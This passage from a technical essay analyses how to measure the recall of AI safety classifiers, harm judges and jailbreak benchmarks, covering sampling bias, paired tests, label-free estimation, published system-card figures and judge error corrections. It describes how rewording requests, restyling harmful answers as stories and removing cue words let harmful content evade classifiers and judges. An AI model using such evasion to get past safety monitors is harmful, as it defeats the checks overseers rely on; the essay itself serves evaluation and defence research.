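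If all 300 misses scored below 0.05, sampling by score would do worse than sampling at random. Reviewers would find an average of 0.7 misses in that band per audit, and about half of audits would find none and estimate recall at 100%. Such low scores are a realistic possibility, since the classifier in the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues made most of its errors with high confidence. An operator can reduce the problem by keeping a large share of the labels for the lowest band and reporting that band's upper limit separately.

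### Starting from known harmful requests

Another approach is to collect requests that are known to be harmful and count how many the classifier flags. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, set out what such a collection can and cannot provide. Recall needs no harmless examples at all. The false positive rate f and the precision also require the prevalence p, the recall r and the share q of all traffic that the classifier flags:

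f = (q − pr) / (1 − p)

precision = pr / q

In the original example, q is 1.094%, p is 0.1% and r is 95%, so the false positive rate is 1% and precision is 8.7%. Similar arithmetic can correct an attack success rate for a judge's errors.

The approach works only if the known harmful requests are a random sample of all harmful requests. In *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) assume this when they use the rankings of known positives to estimate how the unknown ones rank. They note that the assumption fails if items are chosen for labelling in a biased way.

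If every known harmful request came from the classifier's own flags, measured recall would be 100%. A milder bias can also inflate the estimate. Suppose half of the harmful traffic uses old wordings and half uses new ones, and the classifier catches 94% of the old and 46% of the new. True recall is 70%, but if 90% of the known harmful requests use old wordings, measured recall is about 89%.

User reports and investigations can supply cases that the classifier missed, but they have biases of their own. For example, an investigator who starts from one suspicious account may find a hundred requests from the same person.

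Labelling errors also distort measured recall. If 10% of the "known harmful" requests are really harmless, and the classifier flags only 1% of those, a classifier with 95% recall would appear to have 85.6%. Jain and colleagues give a formula that corrects for these errors if the operator knows how common they are. However, it assumes that the mislabelled requests are typical harmless traffic, and disputed cases are usually borderline.

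### Testing a request against its own rewording

A paired test avoids the sampling problem by measuring the change in recall on a fixed set of harmful prompts. The classifier scores each prompt twice, once as written and once reworded. If it catches 380 of 400 prompts as written and 340 after rewording, its recall has fallen from 95% to 85%.

| | Caught after rewording | Missed after rewording | Total |
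|---|---|---|---|
| Caught as written | 330 | 50 | 380 |
| Missed as written | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

Recall falls from 95% to 85%. Only the 60 prompts whose verdict changed can show whether this is more than chance. If rewording had no overall effect, about as many prompts would switch from caught to missed as the other way round. McNemar's test compares the two counts, here b = 50 lost and c = 10 gained:

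χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 60 ≈ 26.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A value of 26.7 would occur by chance about once in four million tests. The size of the loss matters more than its significance, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √56 / 400 ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the loss is therefore about 6 to 14 points.

Pairing helps most when few verdicts change. Suppose rewording makes a classifier miss 12 prompts it had caught and catch 2 it had missed, so that recall falls from 95% to 92.5%. An exact paired test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.013. A test that treats the original and reworded prompts as unrelated samples gives 0.14, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that rewording had no effect on recall.

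Several rewordings of one prompt are not independent evidence, because a prompt that is hard to classify in one wording is often hard in another. Researchers can use one rewording per prompt, or calculate the confidence interval for recall by resampling each prompt's rewordings as a group. The measured recall applies only to the kind of rewording they tested.

### Holding the false positive rate constant

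A loss of recall can mean that the classifier has become worse at separating harmful from harmless text, or only that all its scores have moved. To tell which, researchers need to reword harmless prompts as well.

Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, about four standard deviations apart, and rewording lowers every score by 0.6 standard deviations.

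| Prompts | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Original | 1% | 95% |
| Reworded | Original | 0.17% | 85% |
| Reworded | Reset | 1% | 95% |

Recall falls by ten points, as in the paired test, but here a new threshold recovers all of the loss. If the classifier had still flagged 1% of the harmless rewordings at the original threshold, the two curves would have moved closer together, and no threshold could have restored the original recall without adding false alarms.

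Recall at the original threshold shows how much harmful content the deployed classifier catches now, and recall at the same false positive rate shows how much it could catch after someone resets the threshold. Confusing the two can make an update look better than it is. In DriftGuard's test on hate speech, for example, recall rose, but so did the false positive rate.

Setting a threshold for a strict false positive rate requires many harmless examples. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten false positives, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. This makes the threshold uncertain, and also the recall measured at that threshold.

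### Scoring a classifier over months

A single test after deployment gives one point on a curve. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to summarise the whole curve in *TESSERACT*, a study of classifiers for Android malware, which changes quickly as its authors try to avoid detection. Their measure, area under time, averages performance over N successive test periods:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2

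The sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1, and f(k) is the chosen measure in period k. For a safety classifier, f could be recall at a fixed false positive rate. Three invented classifiers show what the measure captures:

| Classifier | Monthly recall | Area under time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 94%, 93%, 92%, 91%, 70% | 0.905 |
| B | 95%, 75%, 72%, 71%, 70%, 70% | 0.741 |
| C | 90% in every month | 0.900 |

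A and B start and finish at the same recall, but B misses far more harmful requests in between. A also has a slightly larger area than C, although by the last month A misses three times as many harmful requests as C. An operator deciding whether to retrain needs the latest recall as well as the area.

Pendlebury and colleagues also set three conditions for a fair test. All the training examples must be older than all the test examples. Within each test period, malicious and harmless examples must come from the same dates, or a classifier could learn to recognise the date. The share of malicious examples must be realistic, which matters for precision and F1 but not for recall.

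Such a test needs large monthly samples as well as dated prompts. With 100 harmful requests a month, a measured recall of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, so a fall of five points from one month to the next could easily be due to chance.

### Estimating recall without labels

Labels may arrive months late or never. Without them, a shift detector can signal that the inputs have changed, and other methods try to estimate how well the classifier now performs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that no method can make this estimate for every possible shift. Each method relies on an assumption about how the data changed, which unlabelled data alone cannot confirm.

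**Importance weighting** uses old labelled examples but gives more weight to those that resemble the new traffic:

estimated recall = Σ w(x) over flagged harmful examples / Σ w(x) over all harmful examples

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Researchers train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones and calculate the weights from its predictions. The method assumes pure covariate shift and requires the old data to contain some examples of every kind of input in the new traffic.

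Suppose an old test set has 950 bluntly worded harmful requests, of which the classifier catches 930, and 50 indirect ones, of which it catches 20. Recall is 95%. If blunt wording is now half as common in the traffic and indirect wording ten times as common, the weights are 0.5 and 10:

(0.5 × 930 + 10 × 20) / (0.5 × 950 + 10 × 50) ≈ 68%

The method detected a large loss of recall without new labels, but most of the result depends on 50 old examples. The weighted test set is only about as informative as 180 equally weighted examples.

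Importance weighting fails on a new kind of attack because it can only reweight examples already in the data. If GCG prompts became common, the estimated recall of Piet and colleagues' weekly retrained detector could stay near 99.7% while its true recall fell sharply. Leave-one-dataset-out testing gives a better warning of such a loss. Importance weighting also has trouble when harmful requests are rare. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the model that estimates the weights mostly learns how harmless traffic has changed.

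**Average thresholded confidence**, the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence. For a harm score s, a simple measure of confidence is the larger of s and 1 − s. The method has two steps:

1. On old labelled data, choose a cut-off t so that the share of examples with confidence below t equals the classifier's error rate.
2. On new data, use the share of examples with confidence above t as the estimate of accuracy.

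Suppose the classifier got 10% of the old examples wrong, and 10% of them had confidence below t. If 18% of the new examples fall below t, the estimated accuracy on them is 82%. This estimate assumes that the share of examples below t still matches the error rate after the shift, though confidence need not predict correctness for each example.

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would be of little use in the running example. When recall falls from 95% to 70%, accuracy falls only from 98.996% to 98.971%, because almost all requests are harmless. The same loss of recall would lower accuracy by 12.5 points on a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless requests. The operator also cannot apply the method to harmful requests alone, because that requires knowing which requests are harmful, and an operator who knew that could measure recall directly by counting the flags.

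The method can also overlook errors made with high confidence. Suppose the 300 missed requests each have a harm score of 0.02. The classifier's confidence that each is harmless is 0.98, so the method counts them as correct unless t is above 0.98.

**Summed probabilities** treat each score as the chance that the request is harmful. If p(x) is that chance,

estimated recall = Σ p(x) over flagged requests / Σ p(x) over all requests

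This requires the scores to be calibrated on the new traffic, so that 2% of requests with a score of 0.02 are harmful. Raw scores are often uncalibrated even before any shift. In the running example, only 8.7% of flags are correct before the shift, so if the classifier flags everything above 0.5, its scores are not calibrated. The operator would first have to rescale them using labelled traffic.

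Suppose the rescaled scores are right for flagged requests and add up to 700, while the 300 misses score 0.02 each. The misses then count as only 300 × 0.02 = 6 harmful requests. If the harmless unflagged requests all scored zero, estimated recall would be 700 / 706, or 99%, when true recall is 70%. Higher scores on those harmless requests would lower the estimate but would not help find the misses.

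All three methods are therefore least reliable when an unfamiliar attack receives a confidently low score. They can still help an operator decide how to spend a labelling budget. For example, large importance weights identify kinds of text that have become more common, which reviewers should sample more heavily.

### What OpenAI publishes

Published recall figures nearly always come from a fixed test set, so they depend on what that set contains. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives separate results for two classifiers that run in sequence. A fast topical classifier decides whether content concerns biology, and a reasoning model then checks the biological content for dangerous help.

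The topical classifier had 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision on data that resembled production traffic. Recall here is the share of biological content the classifier caught, whether or not that content was harmful, and OpenAI had chosen the threshold to catch at least 95% of it. The labels were synthetic. If a model produced them, biological content that both that model and the classifier failed to recognise would not count as a miss.

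The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a much harder set, which biology experts labelled by hand. The set included borderline cases and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so it is unsuitable for comparing the two versions. Recall may well be higher than 83.8% on ordinary harmful traffic, but it could be much lower on jailbreaks that nobody has discovered yet.

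If both figures applied to the same harmful traffic and the two classifiers' misses were independent, the system would catch about 80% of that traffic. OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6 come from a different mixture of difficult cases, so they are not comparable with those for ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a mixture similar to GPT-5.6's, with synthetic examples of behaviour not yet observed in production. OpenAI tests the two tiers together and finds that its reasoning monitor performs comparably to GPT-5.5's. The synthetic examples are meant to cover new inputs, but they can only represent behaviour that someone thought to generate.

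OpenAI tested Astra's own refusals directly on jailbreaks from a new source. Half the prompts in its fixed set came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. OpenAI describes no such split for the monitor's recall test. It also warns that scores on the model's responses are generally not comparable between system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

Some system cards give no recall figure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes a two-tier cybersecurity monitor but doesn't state how much it catches. OpenAI also publishes tests of the model's own responses, using some prompts selected because a classifier had flagged them. Selecting prompts this way to test the classifier itself would cause verification bias. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a biology model for approved organisations. No automated monitors block that model's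 responses in real time, and classifiers only help to identify misuse afterwards.

### An independent comparison

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, tested guard models and moderation services on the same 7,232 prompts. NVIDIA makes several of the guards, but Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently. The prompts come from three public datasets:

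| Dataset | Year | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 2024 | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts |
| ToxicChat | 2023 | 5,083 | Real user prompts, about 7% toxic |
| XSTest | 2023 | 450 | 250 safe prompts with alarming words, 200 unsafe prompts |

Artificial Analysis reports recall together with specificity, the share of safe prompts that a guard allows (one minus the false positive rate), so readers can see when a guard achieves high recall by blocking too many safe prompts. But the comparison reduces each guard's output to a safe-or-unsafe verdict, so it does not show recall at a common false positive rate. Guards with different default thresholds could rank differently at a common rate.

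The headline measure is F1, averaged over the datasets with equal weight. F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are in a dataset, so a guard with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would score about 65% on ToxicChat and 86% on XSTest, even though it recognises harm equally well in both. The smallest dataset also counts as much as the largest, so one verdict on an XSTest prompt affects the average far more than one on a ToxicChat prompt.

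The three datasets vary somewhat, but all have been public since 2024 or earlier, so guard developers may have trained on them or on closely related data. WildGuardTest, for example, is part of the same collection as WildGuard's training data. Some apparent misses may also reflect different definitions of harm. Artificial Analysis gave guards that accept a written policy the same broad policy for all three datasets, although the datasets' labels follow different rules.

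### Comparing the figures with GovAI's proposed standard

These recall figures cover some kinds of shift to different degrees, but none compares recall on original requests with recall on rewordings of the same requests, or tracks an unchanged classifier's recall over time.

| Classifier | Recall | Shifted inputs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, topical classifier | 96.0% | None described |
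| ChatGPT agent, reasoning monitor | 83.8% | Jailbreaks that an earlier monitor missed |
| GPT-5.6, biology and cybersecurity | 94.8% and 80.6% | Some, through synthetic examples |
| Guards tested by Artificial Analysis | Varies by guard and dataset | Differences between three older public sources |

The research organisation GovAI argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, it recommends that companies report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and false positive rates on benign prompts.

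OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT agent meet little of this recommendation. They come from internal test sets, aren't broken down by type of biological risk, and include precision instead of the false positive rate. Calculating the false positive rate from precision requires knowing what share of the test data concerned biology. For the topical classifier, the rate would be 1.8% if that share were 5%, and 8.6% if it were 20%. Artificial Analysis meets more of the recommendation because it uses public data and reports specificity, but its datasets cover general harm, not biological misuse in particular.

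GovAI also wants companies to report how easily someone can bypass their safeguards. OpenAI publishes such evidence for ChatGPT agent. Sixteen experienced testers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched them all. These results show that determined experts could find failures, but recall can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many similar attacks remain.

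Another recommendation is to assess each major form of deployment separately. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI uses classifiers to block high-risk messages when it retains no user data and the user has not joined its programme for vetted security professionals. When it does retain data, it relies on monitoring and later action against accounts, so one recall figure for the model would not describe both arrangements.

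The recommendation most relevant to drift is that companies should report how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. To show a loss of recall, such a report would need the date of each test, the false positive rate, and the same classifier's results on old and new inputs.

*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed standard, developed with advice from 23 experts, for how companies should report tests of a model's dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each contained useful details missing from the other two. STREAM does not cover how much misuse a model's classifiers catch.

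## Judges and benchmarks that stand in for safety

If a judge loses recall, it counts more harmful answers as harmless, so the model under test looks safer than it is. A benchmark can similarly mislead if its prompts differ from the requests that people with harmful aims would send.

### How a test produces an attack success rate

A jailbreak test reduces a model's answers to many harmful requests to a single percentage. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the process, which has five main steps:

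1. Researchers choose a set of harmful requests.
2. An attack method rewrites each request or changes the model's settings.
3. The model answers each request once or many times.
4. A judge labels each answer as a success or a failure for the attack.
5. The researchers combine the labels for each request and report the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

The rule for combining labels can affect an attack's measured success rate as much as the attack itself does. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack produced 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while the older attack produced only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers will include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

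Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B each unmodified request 50 times, using a setting that makes answers more random. The judge labelled at least one answer a success for 83% of the requests. Other researchers had reported an 88% success rate for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2, though with a slightly different judge.

Sampling more answers per request also raises the chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently of each other. If one flagged answer counts as a successful attack, the measured attack success rate would be 1% with one answer per request, 39% with 50 and 98% with 392.

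### How judge errors enter the rate

For one answer per request, the expected result is

observed rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 20% of requests, and the judge has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5%. The observed rate is

0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 18% + 4% = 22%

The two kinds of error nearly cancel, because the judge misses 2% of all answers and wrongly flags 4%. Now suppose a new attack leads the model to answer in an unfamiliar style, and the judge's recall falls to 0.66:

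0.66 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 13.2% + 4% = 17.2%

The attack success rate has fallen by almost five points, but the model gives harmful answers just as often as before. A developer who had changed the model between the two tests could easily attribute the drop to that change.

Judge errors can also make two equally safe models appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second.

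Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and each attack.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows:

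estimated true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this method to language models that act as judges. The judge's recall and false positive rate come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled.

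With the original judge, the correction recovers the true rate:

(22% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 20%

If recall has fallen to 0.66 but the researchers still use the old figure, they get

(17.2% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) ≈ 14.4%

The correction made the estimate worse, since the uncorrected rate of 17.2% was closer to 20%. Using the new recall would make the denominator 61% and bring the estimate back to 20%.

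The next table repeats the calculation for a safer model and a less safe one.

| True rate | Observed, recall 0.90 | Observed, recall 0.66 | Corrected with the old recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 14.4% |
| 80% | 73.0% | 53.8% | 57.4% |

An outdated recall figure makes the corrected rate about 28% too low in every row. For the safest model, nearly all the flags are false positives, so the observed rate hardly changes when recall falls. The judge could lose most of its recall on such a model without anyone noticing.

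The correction also requires the judge to do better than chance, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as a recall above the false positive rate. As the two rates approach each other, the correction's denominator approaches zero, and small errors in the calibration figures become large errors in the result.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly wrong an evaluation can go when researchers use one calibration set for two models. Mistral Large judged whether answers to biology questions were correct, not whether they were harmful. The gap between its recall and its false positive rate was 38 points on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 9 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

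| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared calibration, the correction gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Separate calibration removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the share of correct answers in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. Its estimate was in the right direction but overstated the lead.

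This kind of correction doesn't help if the judge flags nothing. When the observed rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for defects in an AI agent's conversations and had a recall of about 0.2. In one batch, it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

The safest remedy is to label a fresh random sample of answers from each test, including answers the judge did not flag. This is much easier than auditing live traffic because harmful answers are far more common in an attack test. If 20% of answers are harmful, a sample of 500 would contain about 100 harmful ones. That would be enough to estimate the true rate to within 3.5 points without using the judge, and to estimate a judge's recall of 0.66 to within about nine points.

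### The same answer told as a story

A change of style alone can reduce recall by as much as in the example. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 answers from a public dataset, half of them harmful. A language model, instructed to keep the meaning and keywords, rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. Human annotation of the rewritten answers, done without seeing the original labels, matched those labels in 99–100% of cases.

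The table shows the share of harmful answers each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Each percentage rests on only 50 harmful answers, so the 24-point rise for the HarmBench classifier represents 12 answers. If no answers switched the other way, an exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for that rise and 0.002 for ShieldGemma's. WildGuard's rise represents five answers and could be chance, with a p-value of 0.06. (The paper's text gives this rise as 12 points, but its table shows 10.)

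The judges that missed more harmful stories also produced fewer false positives. The HarmBench classifier's false positive rate fell from 22% to 14%, ShieldGemma's from 10% to 4% and WildGuard's from 12% to 6%. Part of the change is therefore a general shift towards "safe" verdicts, but not all of it, because the gap between the HarmBench classifier's recall and its false positive rate also narrowed, from 66 to 50 points.

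With these error rates, the style of the answers could change a published result. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 20%, the HarmBench classifier would report about 35% on answers in the original style and 24% on stories. Correcting the 24% with error rates from the original style would give 3%, far below the true rate, even if those error rates came from accurate human labels.

Eiras and colleagues found that rewriting barely affected Llama Guard 3 8B, but Pinneri and Louizos found that rewording often reversed its "unsafe" verdicts. The two results are compatible. Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to openly harmful requests, with instructions to keep the keywords, while Pinneri and Louizos used short, often ambiguous statements about social groups.

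Eiras and colleagues also altered answers to mislead the judges. Every judge missed more harmful answers under at least one alteration, and WildGuard missed all of them.

### Four judges close to a coin flip

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on the kind of answers they meet in attack research. The study used 100 requests from HarmBench and four models: Gemma 3 1B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. It compared five attacks:

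- Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged.
- GCG is the automated string search that Piet and colleagues also tested.
- GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's verdicts to guide the same search.
- PAIR has a second language model revise the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with small random changes.

People rated the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then took equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each pair of model and attack, 2,746 answers in total, so guessing would be right half the time.

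The four judges were Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. The study gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another. It attributes the poor results to three shifts:

- **Attack shift:** attacks can produce distorted answers unlike those on which developers validated the judges. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.
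- **Model shift:** each model has its own style. On direct prompts, the HarmBench classifier was right for 45% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B.
- **Data shift:** some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

The way the researchers selected answers for labelling limits these conclusions. They first ran a different judge, StrongREJECT, on every answer and sent only the answers it flagged to human annotators, because labelling the rest would have used up their budget on obvious refusals. This removed nearly all the easy harmless answers and left only the harmless answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

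Suppose a test produces 9,000 harmless answers and StrongREJECT wrongly flags 1,000 of them. A second judge wrongly flags 600 of those 1,000 and 100 of the other 8,000. Its false positive rate is 7.8% over all harmless answers but 60% over those StrongREJECT flagged. Near-chance accuracy in this study therefore means that the judges add little as a second opinion on answers StrongREJECT has flagged, though they may perform better than chance across everything a model produces.

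The design also can't measure StrongREJECT's recall, because no human saw the harmful answers it missed (verification bias). The study measures the other four judges' recall only on harmful answers that StrongREJECT caught, which may well be easier to catch than the rest. The study is therefore mainly evidence about false positives.

The study reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, so about 22% of the flagged answers were harmful. The text swaps the percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless, but it also reports fewer answers at higher harm ratings, which supports the counts. It gives the total as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first is correct if the sizes of the two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, are correct.

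With so many false positives, an attack can appear successful simply by producing more answers for the judge to get wrong. On Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The researchers made this correction by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. For one answer per request,

observed rate × precision = recall × true rate

This correction removes the false positives but does not add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. In the earlier example, it would lower the observed rate from 22% to 18%, or from 17.2% to 13.2% after recall fell. Both corrected rates are below the true rate of 20%, so a judge with low recall could still make a model look much safer than it is.

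The study also found that people rated answers from late in an attack's search no more harmful than earlier ones. The attacks may learn to raise a judge's score without obtaining more harmful answers. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. But selection may explain part of the result. The researchers acknowledge that every answer in the sample had already passed StrongREJECT, so the early answers included few ordinary refusals.

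Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because judges that make the same mistakes provide little independent evidence. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that all the other judges had misclassified.

The researchers propose using only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Part of this gain probably comes from using the same labels to choose the requests and measure accuracy. The smaller benchmark might also leave out the kinds of harm that most need attention. Their sounder suggestion is to collect several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, ten would include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time.

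The human labels are a proxy too. Annotators judged whether the model had tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work. A model that confidently gave useless instructions could receive the highest harm rating, so even a perfectly corrected rate would measure compliance rather than the help an attacker received.

### Benchmark prompts that announce their purpose

Even a perfect judge would give misleading results if the benchmark's requests were unlike those of real attackers. Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, depend too much on "triggering cues", words and phrases that openly signal harm. They suspect that models refuse because of these cues rather than the harmful intent.

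By one measure of similarity, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set. At a looser threshold, only about 11% are unique, compared with 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so 520 refusals are much weaker evidence of safety than they would be if the prompts were all distinct.

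Golchin and Wetter removed the near-duplicates and had GPT-5.1 rewrite each remaining prompt to remove the triggering cues but keep its aim. They compared ten models' answers to the original and rewritten prompts. They also tested the StrongREJECT prompt set (not the judge trained to accompany it) after removing the prompts it shares with AdvBench. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Original | Rewritten |
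|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

ZDNet Korea reported slightly different averages from an earlier version of the paper, including a rise from 5.4% to 86.8% on AdvBench.

Scores on the original prompts were also a poor guide to which models would be safest on the rewritten ones. On AdvBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered none of the original prompts harmfully, but after rewriting it had the highest attack success rate of the ten models, 95.7%. On HarmBench, GPT-4o went from 0.5%, the joint lowest rate, to 89.0%, the highest. This pattern did not recur on StrongREJECT.

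This comparison is fair only if the rewritten prompts have the same harmful aim as the originals. No human checked this for every prompt. GPT-4o described the harm sought in each original prompt, and GPT-5.1 judged each answer against that description. GPT-5.1 was supposed to rate an answer as safer if the rewriting had lost the original aim. A rewritten prompt counted as a successful attack only if GPT-5.1 judged the answer both unsafe and practical in the real world. An original prompt needed only an unsafe answer to count, so in this respect the comparison was stricter on the rewritten prompts.

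GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. If it wrongly classed a rewritten prompt as keeping its original aim, it might make the same mistake when judging the answer. To check the judge, Golchin and Wetter had three experts label 100 answers. GPT-5.1's labels matched the majority's for 90% of the answers on safety and 94% on practicality. The experts agreed with each other less often, 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality.

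Agreement alone doesn't determine a judge's recall or false positive rate. If most of the sampled answers were harmful, a judge could reach 90% agreement while wrongly flagging half of the harmless ones. But judge error is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If half the sample came from rewritten prompts and all ten disagreements on safety were false positives among those answers, the measured rate would be about 20 points too high, and the true rate for AdvBench would still be around 67%.

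It is harder to judge how much the answers would help. Some of the published examples describe general tactics, and the experts rated practicality by reading the answers, without testing whether the advice worked or checking whether it was already easy to find. The standard for paraphrases given earlier requires that a complete answer to the rewritten prompt also satisfy the original request. GPT-5.1's practicality rating reasonably approximates that standard, but it is another proxy.

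Golchin and Wetter attribute the increase to the missing cues, but their design can't establish that cause. The rewriting changed the setting of requests as well as their vocabulary, and either could have made the models more likely to answer. They also don't show how real attackers write, since they compare the benchmarks with mathematics problems rather than harmful requests from real traffic. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a low attack success rate on AdvBench is weak evidence of how a model will respond to requests whose purpose is less obvious.

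They also let GPT-5.1 revise failed prompts repeatedly, which raised attack success rates to between 90% and 100%. These figures need more caution than those from a single rewriting. Only failed prompts were retried, so each round added another chance of a false positive from the judge, as in Best-of-N.

### Test questions that pass an overlap check

Benchmark scores also become unreliable when a model has trained on the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Developers usually check for it by searching the training data for text that matches the test. This search is a classifier, and it loses recall on rephrased questions much as a safety classifier does on rephrased requests.

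For GPT-3, OpenAI counted a match of 13 consecutive words or word-like units as contamination. A 40-word question contains 28 sequences of 13 words, and replacing only the 13th, 26th and 39th words changes all of them, so the search finds no match.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on rephrased test questions that an overlap check could not detect, to test the effect.

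| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

The programming score was higher than GPT-4's 67.0% at the time. The researchers deliberately trained on the whole test, 16 times over for MMLU, so these results are close to worst cases. They show how far a score can rise without a detectable match, but they don't measure how much accidental contamination had raised published scores.

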